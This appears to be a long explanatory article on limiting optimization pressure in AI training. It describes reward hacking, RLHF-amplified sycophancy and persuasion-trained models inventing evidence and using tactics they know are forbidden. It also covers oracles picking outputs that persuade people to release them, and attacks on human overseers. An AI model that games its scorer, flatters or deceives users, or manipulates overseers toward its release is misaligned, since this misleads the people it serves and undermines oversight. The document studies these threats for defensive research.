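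A developer can avoid this deduction by measuring overrating separately. Overrating alone is never negative, so Taylor's theorem applies to it directly and underrated answers cannot cancel it out. But measuring it requires checking individual answers against the truth, not just comparing the average score with average quality.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games. In all three, they beat agents trained to maximize a flawed score, but they clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in only one. No human raters took part, and the quantilizers only approximated the ones in the theorems.

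### Exploits that are already common, or very costly

A cap on selection strength protects against rare exploits. If an exploit always outscores other outputs, best-of-16 selects it 56% of the time when it appears in 5% of base outputs, and 97% of the time when it appears in 20%. Best-of-16 can multiply an exploit's probability by at most 16, so the cap guarantees nothing for exploits in more than one-sixteenth of base outputs, where that limit exceeds 100%.

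Many of the features that sway raters are probably this common. A model that imitates people will often write in a confident tone, and answers commonly state a single dose of lisinopril without qualification. The cap protects better against unusual exploits, such as a specific false citation that convinces nearly everyone.

A developer who wants to know the remaining risk must estimate how common exploits are in the base distribution. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 with 95% confidence requires checking about 30,000 base outputs and finding no exploits. The people checking those outputs also need better information than the raters had.

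Even a rare exploit may do too much harm. Over a million questions, the base model in the running example would give about 100 exploitative answers, best-of-4 about 400, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 up to 10,000. Those numbers might be acceptable if the answers are flattery, but not if they recommend a lethal dose. Taylor's theorem only limits the expected cost to a multiple of the base distribution's, so it doesn't guarantee a tolerable cost if the base distribution's is already intolerable.

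MIRI reports that Taylor noted a related weakness in quantilizers, which do badly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low value. The base distribution may then be acceptable only because large benefits offset large harms, and a quantilizer can multiply the harms without keeping the benefits.

### Repeated selection multiplies the limit

Developers often train a model to imitate its own selected outputs and then select again from the new model. Sessa and colleagues point out that best-of-n applied to a best-of-n distribution is the same as best-of-n² applied to the original. Five rounds of best-of-16 are therefore equivalent to taking the best of 16^5, or 1,048,576, original outputs. With an exploit that starts at one in 10,000:

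| Rounds of best-of-16 | Factor allowed | Chance of selecting the exploit | KL divergence from the original model (nats, at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.16% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 256 | 2.5% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 34% | 7.3 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 99.9% | 10.1 |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | almost 100% | 12.9 |

A developer who measures only how far the model has moved since the previous round will see a small change each time, never more than 1.84 nats. Twenty rounds of best-of-2 allow the same total factor as five rounds of best-of-16. Sessa and colleagues designed their method to use this compounding, so that a model can keep improving without anyone choosing a large n in advance.

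The calculation assumes that the model imitates each round's winners perfectly and that the same scorer judges every round. Imperfect imitation might lose a rare exploit. New raters might also reject an answer that persuaded the old ones, but if they share the old raters' weakness, the factor still multiplies with each round.

Training with a KL penalty has the same loophole. The penalty measures distance from a reference policy, and some developers reset that reference to the latest policy during training. If every round reaches its optimal policy under an unchanged reward, five rounds have the same effect as one round with a penalty a fifth as strong. Huang and colleagues prove, for simplified models, that repeated resets let training approach the highest possible reward even when each round is heavily penalized.

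Huang and colleagues regard this as an advantage, and it addresses a real problem. In a case they construct, training with a fixed reference makes the best response exponentially rare even while the average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. Resetting the reference avoids this. But their analysis treats the reward as the true goal. If the reward is a rater's flawed verdict, training that approaches the highest possible reward moves toward whatever output the rater scores highest, even if that output is an exploit.

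The limit can also multiply across replies in a single conversation. If a developer uses best-of-4 for each of ten replies, a particular sequence can become up to 4^10 times as likely, again about a million. This is why, as MIRI notes, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If each reply does separate harm, such as by giving a wrong dose, the expected total harm still rises by at most a factor of four. The larger factor matters when the harm depends on the sequence of replies, as when a model gradually talks a rater into a false belief.

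The guarantee holds over a whole training run only if the developer measures the total factor from a fixed starting model. If a combined limit of 16 is split equally across five rounds, each round gets a factor of only about 1.74, which is less than best-of-2 allows.

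## Does limiting optimization pressure work in practice?

In experiments with simulated raters, limiting selection or training usually avoids the worst damage. Choosing the limit is harder, because the right one depends on the scorer, the task and the policy, and the proxy score doesn't indicate what it is.

### The first overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as their simulated rater. They had it label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against each proxy and tracked the simulated rater's score, which rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and counting the starting score as zero, they fitted two formulas:

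- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly errors reduce that improvement. Both vary with the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the best n were 10, the gain would disappear by about n = 740. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

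The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and also held on new data up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels raised the gold score, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so within this size range the more capable policy did not overoptimize sooner. These were GPT-3 models from 2022, so the result is weak evidence about today's models.

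In the experiment, adding a KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at any given KL divergence but did not raise its gold score. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, limiting how far the policy moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their training settings, and later experiments suggest that it did.

### How hard to select

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to an auction in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the scorer has probably overrated the draft it scores highest. The paper proves that, under common conditions, average quality changes direction at most once as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. With a single turning point, a developer can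 find the best n by a simple search. The paper's algorithm for this, HedgeTune, needs a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores.

They also tune soft best-of-n, which picks each draft with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). With λ = 10 and three drafts scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the top draft is picked 72% of the time and the second 27%. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n, and at λ = 0 every draft is equally likely.

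Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of unusual answers instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When an answer is unlike those, the network predicts badly, and they subtract a multiple of its error from the answer's score. They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B, drawing up to 512 answers per question. They trained the network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly at the best n and at n = 512:

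| Task | Reward model alone | Typicality alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard, mixed reasoning | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The correction prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tasks, picking the most typical answer worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's score. Against human raters, this defence would have the same weakness as a cap on n, because an answer that confidently gives a single dose of lisinopril is typical.

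Steep declines like these may be uncommon with larger reward models. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) ranked the answers to each question by score and measured how often answers at each rank were correct. At n = 64, about 47% of best-of-n's picks come from the highest-scoring 1% of outputs. Drawing more samples can therefore make the picks worse only if correctness drops as scores rise, usually near the top of the ranking. A reward model's average accuracy may not show such a drop.

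The analysis covered 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as the average answer. All six exceptions were in one programming task. Of the models in those exceptions, Eurus-RM-7B did best when choosing from two answers and lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by the time it was choosing from 32. For three others, including Nemotron-340B, any selection made results worse, by 7.6 to 17.1 points when choosing from 32 answers.

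Gui and colleagues then used half of the questions to set a cap on n wherever the top answers looked bad, and tested the cap on the other half. Compared with always using n = 32, the caps raised correctness by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and by 0.85 points on average over all 65. Soft best-of-n did about as well, with gains of 9.2 and 0.68 points. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a cap would help nearly as well as their new measure did.

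In a separate test with 256 answers per question, Gui and colleagues found no clear decline on GSM8K or MATH-500 when the reward model saw both question and answer. Yu and colleagues did find a decline on the same tasks, but they used a different policy and mostly smaller reward models. When one of Gui and colleagues' reward models saw only the answer, correctness peaked at 4 answers per question and was 6 points lower at 256. This resembles the QuALITY experiment, whose reward model never saw the passage. But masking the question while keeping the usual conversation format caused no clear decline, so the missing format may have caused the drop.

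Robotics gives a less favourable picture of soft selection. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had a simulated robot arm choose among up to 75 candidate movements, using a scorer with deliberate errors. Across 60 tasks, going from one candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to only 47.0%, while a perfect scorer reached 49.8%. Soft selection among the 75 then helped somewhat:

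| Error in the scorer | Safe completion, hard → soft | Safety violations, hard → soft |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so chance alone could produce a four-point difference fairly often. The table also shows a different softness setting for each error, and each setting was chosen from four after the results were known. A developer who doesn't know which error the scorer makes would have to guess the setting.

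### Holding training back

A KL penalty subtracts a term from the reward for each output. The term is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Early stopping leaves the reward unchanged and ends training at a chosen point.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found that resetting the reference model to the latest policy does more in practice than weaken the KL penalty, which is all it does in theory. The models learned to summarize Reddit posts, with a large reward model as simulated rater. A policy with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time with a tuned KL penalty and 78.1% of the time with resets. No weaker fixed penalty matched the result with resets. Two of the other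 three policies also improved, while the fourth stayed at about 82%.

Their explanation is that long training between resets moves the policy to a region where small changes in its weights barely affect the score. *Gradient regularization* aims for such regions directly. The gradient measures how steeply the proxy score changes with the weights, and the method subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared size from the training objective. The idea is that many exploits are narrow peaks in the proxy score, such as an odd format that a judge model happens to overrate, and that the policy will avoid them if the objective penalizes steep regions.

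The team tested this on open-ended instructions, where GPT-4.1-nano compared the answers with reference answers. They also tested it on GSM8K, where a small judge model gave the reward and the table reports true accuracy:

| Limit on training | Instructions, 3-billion-parameter policy: win rate | GSM8K, 1.5-billion-parameter policy: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% |
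| None | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| Reference resets | 49.2% | – |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 67.8% |

Without any limit on optimization pressure, training on GSM8K nearly destroyed the policy's accuracy, even though the judge could see the correct answer. In a similar run with a smaller policy, the outputs filled up with extra brackets and formatting tags that fooled the judge. A KL penalty clearly helped here, unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

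*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that weakens individual training updates instead. Each update makes an output more or less likely depending on whether it scored above or below the average for its prompt. The method calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to reverse the update's direction, and gives less weight to outputs where a small change would be enough. In most of the settings tested, it beat the alternatives, as judged by another reward model.

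Both methods target places where the reward model's scores are unstable. This suits prediction errors, but errors learned from raters can be stable. Thousands of phrasings sound confident, and a reward model trained on hurried raters' judgments may score all of them too highly, even after small changes to the model. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularization could steer a policy towards broad, flat errors, though they saw no such case. They were unlikely to see a rater error in the instruction task, because GPT-4.1-nano supplied both the training preferences and the final judgments.

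### When a small KL divergence allows a huge error

A KL penalty can also fail when the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that some policies can then earn unlimited proxy reward while being no better than the base model. The paper also proves that if the errors are light-tailed, so that extreme values are exceedingly rare, relaxing the penalty lets the optimal policy reach any level of true quality.

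A KL penalty can fail to prevent over-optimization when the scorer's errors have a heavy tail. Suppose a policy changes so that one answer in a thousand comes from the trillionth of outputs that the scorer overrates most, while the rest stay the same. The KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.02 nats. If the errors have a light tail, with the chance of an error above t falling like e^(−t), those outputs are overrated by about 28 points and the average score rises by 0.03. If the tail is heavy and the chance falls like 1/t², they are overrated by at least a million points and the average score rises by at least 1,000. No ordinary KL penalty would outweigh that gain. Best-of-n is safer here because it only ranks the outputs.

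Kwa and colleagues measured existing reward models and found errors consistent with light tails. This removes one worry about those models but doesn't show that selection is safe. Gui and colleagues prove that light-tailed errors can still make best-of-n do worse than a random choice if errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones. Suppose good answers are worth 1 and bad ones 0, and the scorer adds normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the good answers and 1 to the bad. A score above 4 requires an error of six standard deviations for a good answer but only four for a bad one, so bad answers are tens of thousands of times more likely to score that high. Human raters could well err this way if they give all sound answers similar marks, while bluffs either fool them completely or fail badly.

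### How training amplifies sycophancy

Some errors can occur without extreme scores or rare outputs. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, such as agreeing that the lisinopril dose they propose is right. Several earlier studies found that some kinds of sycophancy grow during reinforcement learning from human feedback, and suggested that this happens because raters prefer agreeable answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, points out that measuring sycophancy does not identify its mechanism, and describes how optimizing for preferences amplifies sycophancy.

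The e^(r/β) formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty shows how little it takes. Suppose 30% of the base model's answers agree with the user's mistake, and the reward model scores these 0.2 higher than answers that correct it. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/β):

| Penalty weight β | Answers that agree with the mistake | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30% | 0 |
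| 1 | 34% | 0.004 |
| 0.2 | 54% | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 76% | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 1.0 |

Agreement with the user rises from 30% to 76% at a KL divergence of 0.45 nats, about that of best-of-3 sampling. A stronger penalty reduces this amplification, but it also reduces everything else the policy might learn from the same reward. If correct answers also score 0.2 higher than incorrect ones, training amplifies correctness and agreement equally at every β. The developer has to correct the reward itself, for example by subtracting 0.2 from the reward for answers that agree with the user, which requires knowing that the bias exists and how large it is.

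### Why a stopping rule needs outside evidence

Early stopping and tuning n or β all depend on knowing when quality has peaked, which the proxy score can't show. Wahi describes a production system in which an automated procedure revised a model's prompt to score better with a judge model. One revision raised the judge's pass rate for the model's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured, but the model's precision at finding defects did not change.

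Running more checks with the same scorer doesn't help. With noisy object positions, Khattar and colleagues considered only the movements that their faulty scorer predicted to be safe. The robot chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when it had 5 candidates, and in 161 when it had 75. The wider search found more unsafe movements that the scorer predicted to be safe, so no rule based on its predictions could have filtered them out.

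The outside evidence has to come from something the policy was not optimized against, such as experts without a time limit or tests that training never used. HedgeTune and the caps of Gui and colleagues both rely on labels from such sources. Collecting enough labels is expensive, because detecting a five-point drop in accuracy takes nearly 800 checked answers at each of two stages of training. The evidence also becomes less reliable with reuse. If a developer compares 50 versions of a policy on the same checked answers and keeps the best, that is best-of-50 selection against those answers, and the winner's score will be somewhat too high, so the final check needs new questions.

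### Training a model to persuade

Persuasion is a side effect of ordinary training. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to persuade, then tried to limit the damage. The models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, played prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each had three turns and a fixed list of evidence to convince a juror, played by a larger model. The reward was how far the juror's stated probability of conviction rose.

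When the juror's initial probability was 10%, the smaller policy raised it by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 after 100 training steps. Over those steps, the number of invented claims per trial rose from about one to more than six. Training against a more sceptical juror made invention more common. By the end, nearly every trial contained invented evidence, compared with 73% when the juror began at 50%. Making raters harder to convince may therefore not be enough to protect them.

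The team compared several remedies:

- They described permitted and forbidden tactics in the prompt. This reduced forbidden tactics by 6% to 14% before training, but the effect faded as training went on. The policy's reasoning sometimes showed that it knew a tactic was forbidden just before it used it.
- They first trained the policy on clean examples. This reduced forbidden tactics by 16% to 45% at the start, and again the effect shrank during training.
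- They trained the policy to recognize invented evidence. It became almost perfect at this and used forbidden tactics about as often as before.
- They subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of forbidden tactic that a judge model detected. Forbidden tactics fell by 55% to 57% after 200 steps, and by 60% to 72% when the policy had also started from a stronger model's clean examples.

The penalty was the only safeguard that changed what training rewarded, and the only one with a large lasting effect. It also reduced persuasiveness. With the penalty but without the clean examples, the gain in the juror's belief grew by about a quarter during training, compared with three quarters for the smaller policy trained with no safeguards. Coercive tactics fell more than distortion of the facts did.

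The result is weaker than it looks because the same model played the juror, detected forbidden tactics during training, and counted them afterwards. Some of the measured improvement may only mean that this model no longer recognized the tactics. Human readers, or even a different judge model, would have provided an independent check, which a stopping rule also needs.

### Selecting against human voters

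None of these experiments varied selection strength while people judged the results. The human study of QuALITY and programming tasks compared raters' verdicts only before and after training, so it can't show where quality peaked. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, comes closer. Anyone can enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings.

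*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few developers test many model variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. This is best-of-27 selection with human voters as the scorer, except that Meta chose among whole models instead of single answers. Singh and colleagues report that such selection inflated ratings both in simulations and in a live test with their own variants.

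Part of the inflation is luck. If all 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. With only three variants, it would be about 8 points too high. Collecting more votes reduces this error, but not the rest of the inflation, which comes from variants that please voters more without being better.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score and limit each developer to a fixed number of private variants at a time, for example three, which would cap n. After Singh and colleagues first raised concerns in November 2024, the organizers published a policy in which they committed to showing models to voters at consistent rates, but this addressed a different complaint, about how many votes each model receives. The paper discloses that many of its authors worked at Cohere, which competes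 on the same leaderboard.

The case shows that developers do select hard for human approval, and that doing so can raise ratings. We can't tell how much quality suffered, because the votes are the only measure and no one had correct answers to compare them with.

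## How small must an output be before it cannot carry an attack?

Capping selection limits how often a persuasive output appears, but doesn't make that output shorter or less persuasive. Another approach is to make outputs so small that none could mislead the reader. A model that may only reply with one of eight doses of lisinopril can still name the wrong dose, but it can't argue for that dose. A choice among eight options carries 3 bits of information, because each bit doubles the number of possible outputs. Theorists have tried to estimate how many bits are safe and to determine whether people can still do useful work with so few.

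### Choosing from a list of safe answers

An AI system that only answers questions, called an *oracle*, can still affect the world through the people who read its answers, so isolating it from everything else doesn't make it safe. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites a 2012 argument by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolation offers little guarantee if the AI is misaligned with its users.

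*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from a deliberately pessimistic model. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead people to release it, and release earns it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximizes reward will choose such an output. To prevent this, the paper's *low-bandwidth oracle* may only choose from a list of answers its designers believe to be safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the designers would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

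A more intelligent oracle has no advantage here because it must choose from the same list. But the designers must know which messages are dangerous, and Armstrong and O'Rourke don't give a measured value for the critical length.

The reward matters as much as the list. In one of their examples, the oracle names the company whose shares will do best over the next week. It earns 1 if that company comes first and 0 if it comes last, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone finding the answer convincing. For questions without a clear outcome, such as which research project to fund, they suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does. They allow this comparison to be entirely subjective, which brings back a rater who can be wrong, for instance about a project whose results look impressive but are worthless.

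Even a single number can influence the outcome it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated companies whose profits were 70% of what they would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the oracle's published prediction. A company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6. A prediction of 10.5 would come exactly true, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy could raise the company's profit by 75%. To avoid this, they used a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns reward only in occasional episodes where nobody reads its answer and an automatic system checks it. Such an oracle has no reason to manipulate readers, however long its answers are. However, it only works for questions that a machine can grade, and developers mostly rely on raters for the others.

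Safe answers can also add up to a dangerous one. Suppose designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can only check the two together, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both benefit when people read it. The same can happen with one oracle that cares about its total reward over many questions. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) therefore suggests resetting an oracle after each question, and possibly also restricting it to yes or no.

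### Splitting a question into safe pieces

Paul Christiano proposed a way to handle large questions through small inputs, as part of a scheme called *iterated amplification*. In this scheme, a human overseer answers a hard question by delegating parts of it to copies of herself or to models that imitate her. Developers then train a new model to imitate the whole group, and repeat the process with that model.

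Christiano uses *security amplification* to mean combining overseers into a group that is harder to attack than any one member. An *attack* here is an input that makes an overseer stop cooperating honestly, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Adding more copies of an overseer doesn't help, because the same argument would sway all of them.

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), William Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer that readers of Christiano's work often confused. A *high-bandwidth overseer* has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the input as she can. A *low-bandwidth overseer* may process only inputs from a finite set, and passes on other information without looking at it.

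For example, a low-bandwidth overseer might receive the question "Is [answer] safe for [patient]?", where the brackets stand for text she has not opened. She asks one copy of herself which dose [answer] recommends and another whether [patient] has weak kidneys. They reply "10 milligrams" and "yes". She can judge the dose without reading a page of fluent argument. The copy that extracts the dose also delegates, so each copy sees only a few words of the page.

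Christiano's argument that such a group is more secure runs as follows:

1. Imagine a benign random process for producing queries, using any method that isn't actively malicious. Let μ(Q) be the probability that it produces query Q.
2. Define the complexity of Q as −log μ(Q). With logarithms to base 2, a query that turns up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits.
3. Suppose the group can split every query above some basic level of complexity into simpler ones.
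4. Suppose also that the simplest attack on one person is more complex than that basic level.
5. The group can then break any query complex enough to contain an attack into pieces too simple to contain one. The simplest attack on the group is therefore more complex than the simplest attack on a person.
6. Building a group out of such groups raises the threshold again, and Christiano hopes that repeating this eventually puts every attack out of reach.

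Complexity here means rarity, not length. A familiar paragraph could be simpler than a strange five-word phrase.

The third step needs a reason to expect subqueries to be simpler than the original query. Christiano assumes that half the time, the random process first produces some other query and then picks one of the subqueries that would arise in answering it. If each query has 16 subqueries, a subquery's probability is at least 1/32 of the combined probability of all the queries that could lead to it. The subquery is therefore simpler than the original query if the original accounts for less than 1/32 of that total. This means the subquery must omit about 5 bits of information about which query it came from.

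The question "Does [patient] have weak kidneys?" passes this test easily because it could have come from questions about hundreds of drugs. "Is this argument for 40 milligrams of lisinopril convincing?" fails because it could have come from only one question, so an overseer who asks it relays any attack in full.

Christiano was sure this definition of complexity was not the right one and expected that people could improve it. He later wrote that his procedure for splitting tasks could not work on its own, although he still found the general approach plausible.

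### How many inputs are safe?

Christiano felt fairly safe relying on 10^8 queries not to contain an attack, and fairly unsafe with 10^30. He didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear. These sizes correspond to about 27 and 100 bits. Saunders translated them into more familiar units:

| Kind of input | 10^8 possibilities (27 bits) | 10^30 possibilities (100 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
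| Random lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |
| Random words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |

The last row looks too generous, because it implies only about 2.6 bits per word. Even at one bit per character, a low estimate for English, a word and its space carry about 5.5 bits. At that rate, 27 bits is about 5 words and 100 bits is about 18. A chatbot's 200-word answer carries about 1,100 bits, far more than the size Christiano considered unsafe.

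Christiano proposed testing the lower figure by hiring people to look for attacks. At one query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, ten testers would get through about 2 million queries a year. He suspected that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. The ten testers would then match 20 million to 2 billion random queries a year, so checking the equivalent of 100 million seems feasible. Covering 10^30 queries would take 5 × 10^20 years even at 2 billion a year.

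Random sampling could still miss an attack in the set. If an attack has a probability of one in 10^8, then 10^8 random queries have a 37% chance of never producing it. Checking every member of the set, at the same 30 seconds each, would take about 500 person-years, which a large company could afford. It is harder to deal with testers who fall for a false argument, because they won't report it as an attack. Whoever runs the search needs an independent way to tell when testers are wrong, just as experiments on raters need known answers.

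These numbers also apply to a careful overseer. Christiano had in mind a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist who knew about every problem he and others could think of. The limits for ordinary raters, such as contractors with three minutes per answer, could be lower, but nobody has measured them.

### Could a lookup table replace the overseer?

Saunders points out that if an overseer can see only a finite set of inputs, someone could record her reply to each one and use the resulting lookup table in her place. Anyone who doubts that a huge collection of lookup tables could do a task should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

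Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the scheme, made a similar point in the comments on his post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). If people handle only tiny inputs according to fixed instructions, they are "human transistors", and a programmer might as well write the algorithm directly. Christiano replied that people with small inputs can still express far more than hand-written code can. He considered it more important that a programmer's algorithm might work but be exponentially slow, and that amplification could train a model to approximate it at a competitive speed.

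Another advantage of the lookup table is that developers can inspect every entry before anyone uses it. Saunders's post and the discussion of Wei Dai's post both describe preparing the overseer in advance, and a team of researchers could spend weeks on a reply that an overseer would otherwise have to give in minutes. It remains unknown whether a table that small is enough. Christiano called the result an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion or so most common queries, and hoped that enough copies of this overseer could together reason about anything important.

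### Skills that don't survive splitting

Some skills only work on whole inputs. A translator who reads a French sentence may know at once how to put it into English, without being able to explain how. If each overseer sees only a word or two, nobody can use that skill. Wei Dai raised this objection. Christiano accepted it but proposed to keep splitting tasks, even if the group ended up recommending a dictionary. The group could recover some of the lost ability by learning to use outside sources safely, including human translators.

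Wei Dai argued that the same loss affects more important skills. Understanding an ambiguous request, or knowing what a user would object to, also depends on knowledge that people can't put into words. An overseer without this knowledge would take requests too literally. Asked to make money, for example, the resulting AI might hack a bank without realizing that the user would consider this wrong. Learning the missing skills from outside experts raises the original problem again, because long exchanges risk corrupting the experts and short ones don't convey enough.

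Christiano replied that hacking the bank would be an easily avoided failure of competence in an AI that was still trying to help. He hoped that amplification would increase the group's competence, including its ability to understand users. The distinction between incompetence and bad intent matters for an AI that people can still correct, but it helps less with a rater's verdict, because training rewards a wrong verdict whether deception or misunderstanding caused it.

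Christiano also offered some evidence that splitting loses less than one might expect. Saunders quotes his account of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge of what an image shows. One debater might say it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then support this with simpler claims about lines and angles. If the debaters end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed an honest debater could win quite easily.

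Three informal rounds are very weak evidence. A commenter replied that the method only works when people can say what distinguishes the categories. People can reliably tell apart photographs of two similar-looking faces without knowing how they do it, so an honest debater might have no simpler claim to offer. The judge also reads the debaters' words, not just the pixel. The sentence "It's a cat because it has pointy ears" carries around 44 bits in ordinary English, more than Christiano's safe figure.

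### When harmless pieces combine

Even if every overseer is honest and every piece is safe, the group may still be unsafe. Christiano's example splits "What should I do for the user?" into two harmless-looking questions: what the user values, and which action is best according to those values. The first answer can only be an approximation, and answering the second means finding the action that scores highest on that approximation. The group is then overoptimizing again, with its picture of the user as the proxy score.

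Christiano proposed asking instead, "Given my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?" An overseer answering this question can take into account that the guess may be wrong and that the user should be able to correct it. He acknowledged that the people writing the subquestions need to understand which kinds of optimization are dangerous, and that good sense alone isn't enough. He considered this an open theoretical problem.

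In the dosage case, one overseer confirms that doctors prescribe the dose, another that the source exists, and a third that the patient has high blood pressure. All three are right, but the combined verdict is wrong because nobody asked about the patient's kidneys. A policy trained against such a group can get a wrong answer approved by learning which questions the group fails to ask, without misleading any individual member.

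Saunders became more nervous about Christiano's approach after working through the low-bandwidth version. A high-bandwidth system would be easier to build, but one corrupted overseer could spread an attack to the rest. A commenter suggested using a high-bandwidth system briefly to design the low-bandwidth overseer. Another objected that a corrupted system could hide the attack in its design and corrupt the people checking it. Someone replied that a group of 10^20 overseers might almost certainly fail where a group of 10^15 did not, and that the smaller group might be enough, but nobody in the discussion had evidence for either number.

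### Are quantilizers just optimizers with short outputs?

One critic has argued that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a perfect optimizer with a short output. If the quantilizer keeps the top fraction q, the optimizer's output may be at most log2(1/q) bits long. For q = 1/1,024, the limit is 10 bits. The argument has two halves:

- **A quantilizer can match the optimizer.** There are fewer than 2^(n+1) messages of up to n bits, so the best one makes up more than 1/2^(n+1) of them. If such short messages make up a fair share of the base distribution, a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q must pick that message or something at least as good.
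- **The optimizer can match the quantilizer.** A computer can generate a fixed sequence of random-looking outputs from the base distribution. About one in 1,024 of these belongs to the top 1/1,024, so one will almost certainly appear within the first several thousand. The optimizer only has to give its position in the sequence, which takes 10 bits plus a few more.

If the argument holds, limiting selection and limiting output size are the same defence, so any objection to one applies to the other. The critic concluded that quantilizers are a failure, because MIRI had already considered restricting an AI's inputs and outputs and had not been satisfied. The argument could also support a more hopeful conclusion, since a quantilizer with q = 0.01 corresponds to less than 7 bits, well below the 27 that Christiano considered safe.

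The second half of the argument holds for any base distribution that a computer can sample from. The first half holds only if short messages are common in the base distribution and something can turn them into powerful actions. In the critic's example, an AI walks to a computer and types in a program. A short program could specify the most persuasive essay for a particular rater. But if a language model would write that essay only once in a trillion answers, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would produce it at most once in ten billion. For ordinary answers from a language model, a quantilizer can therefore be much safer than an optimizer with the same number of bits.

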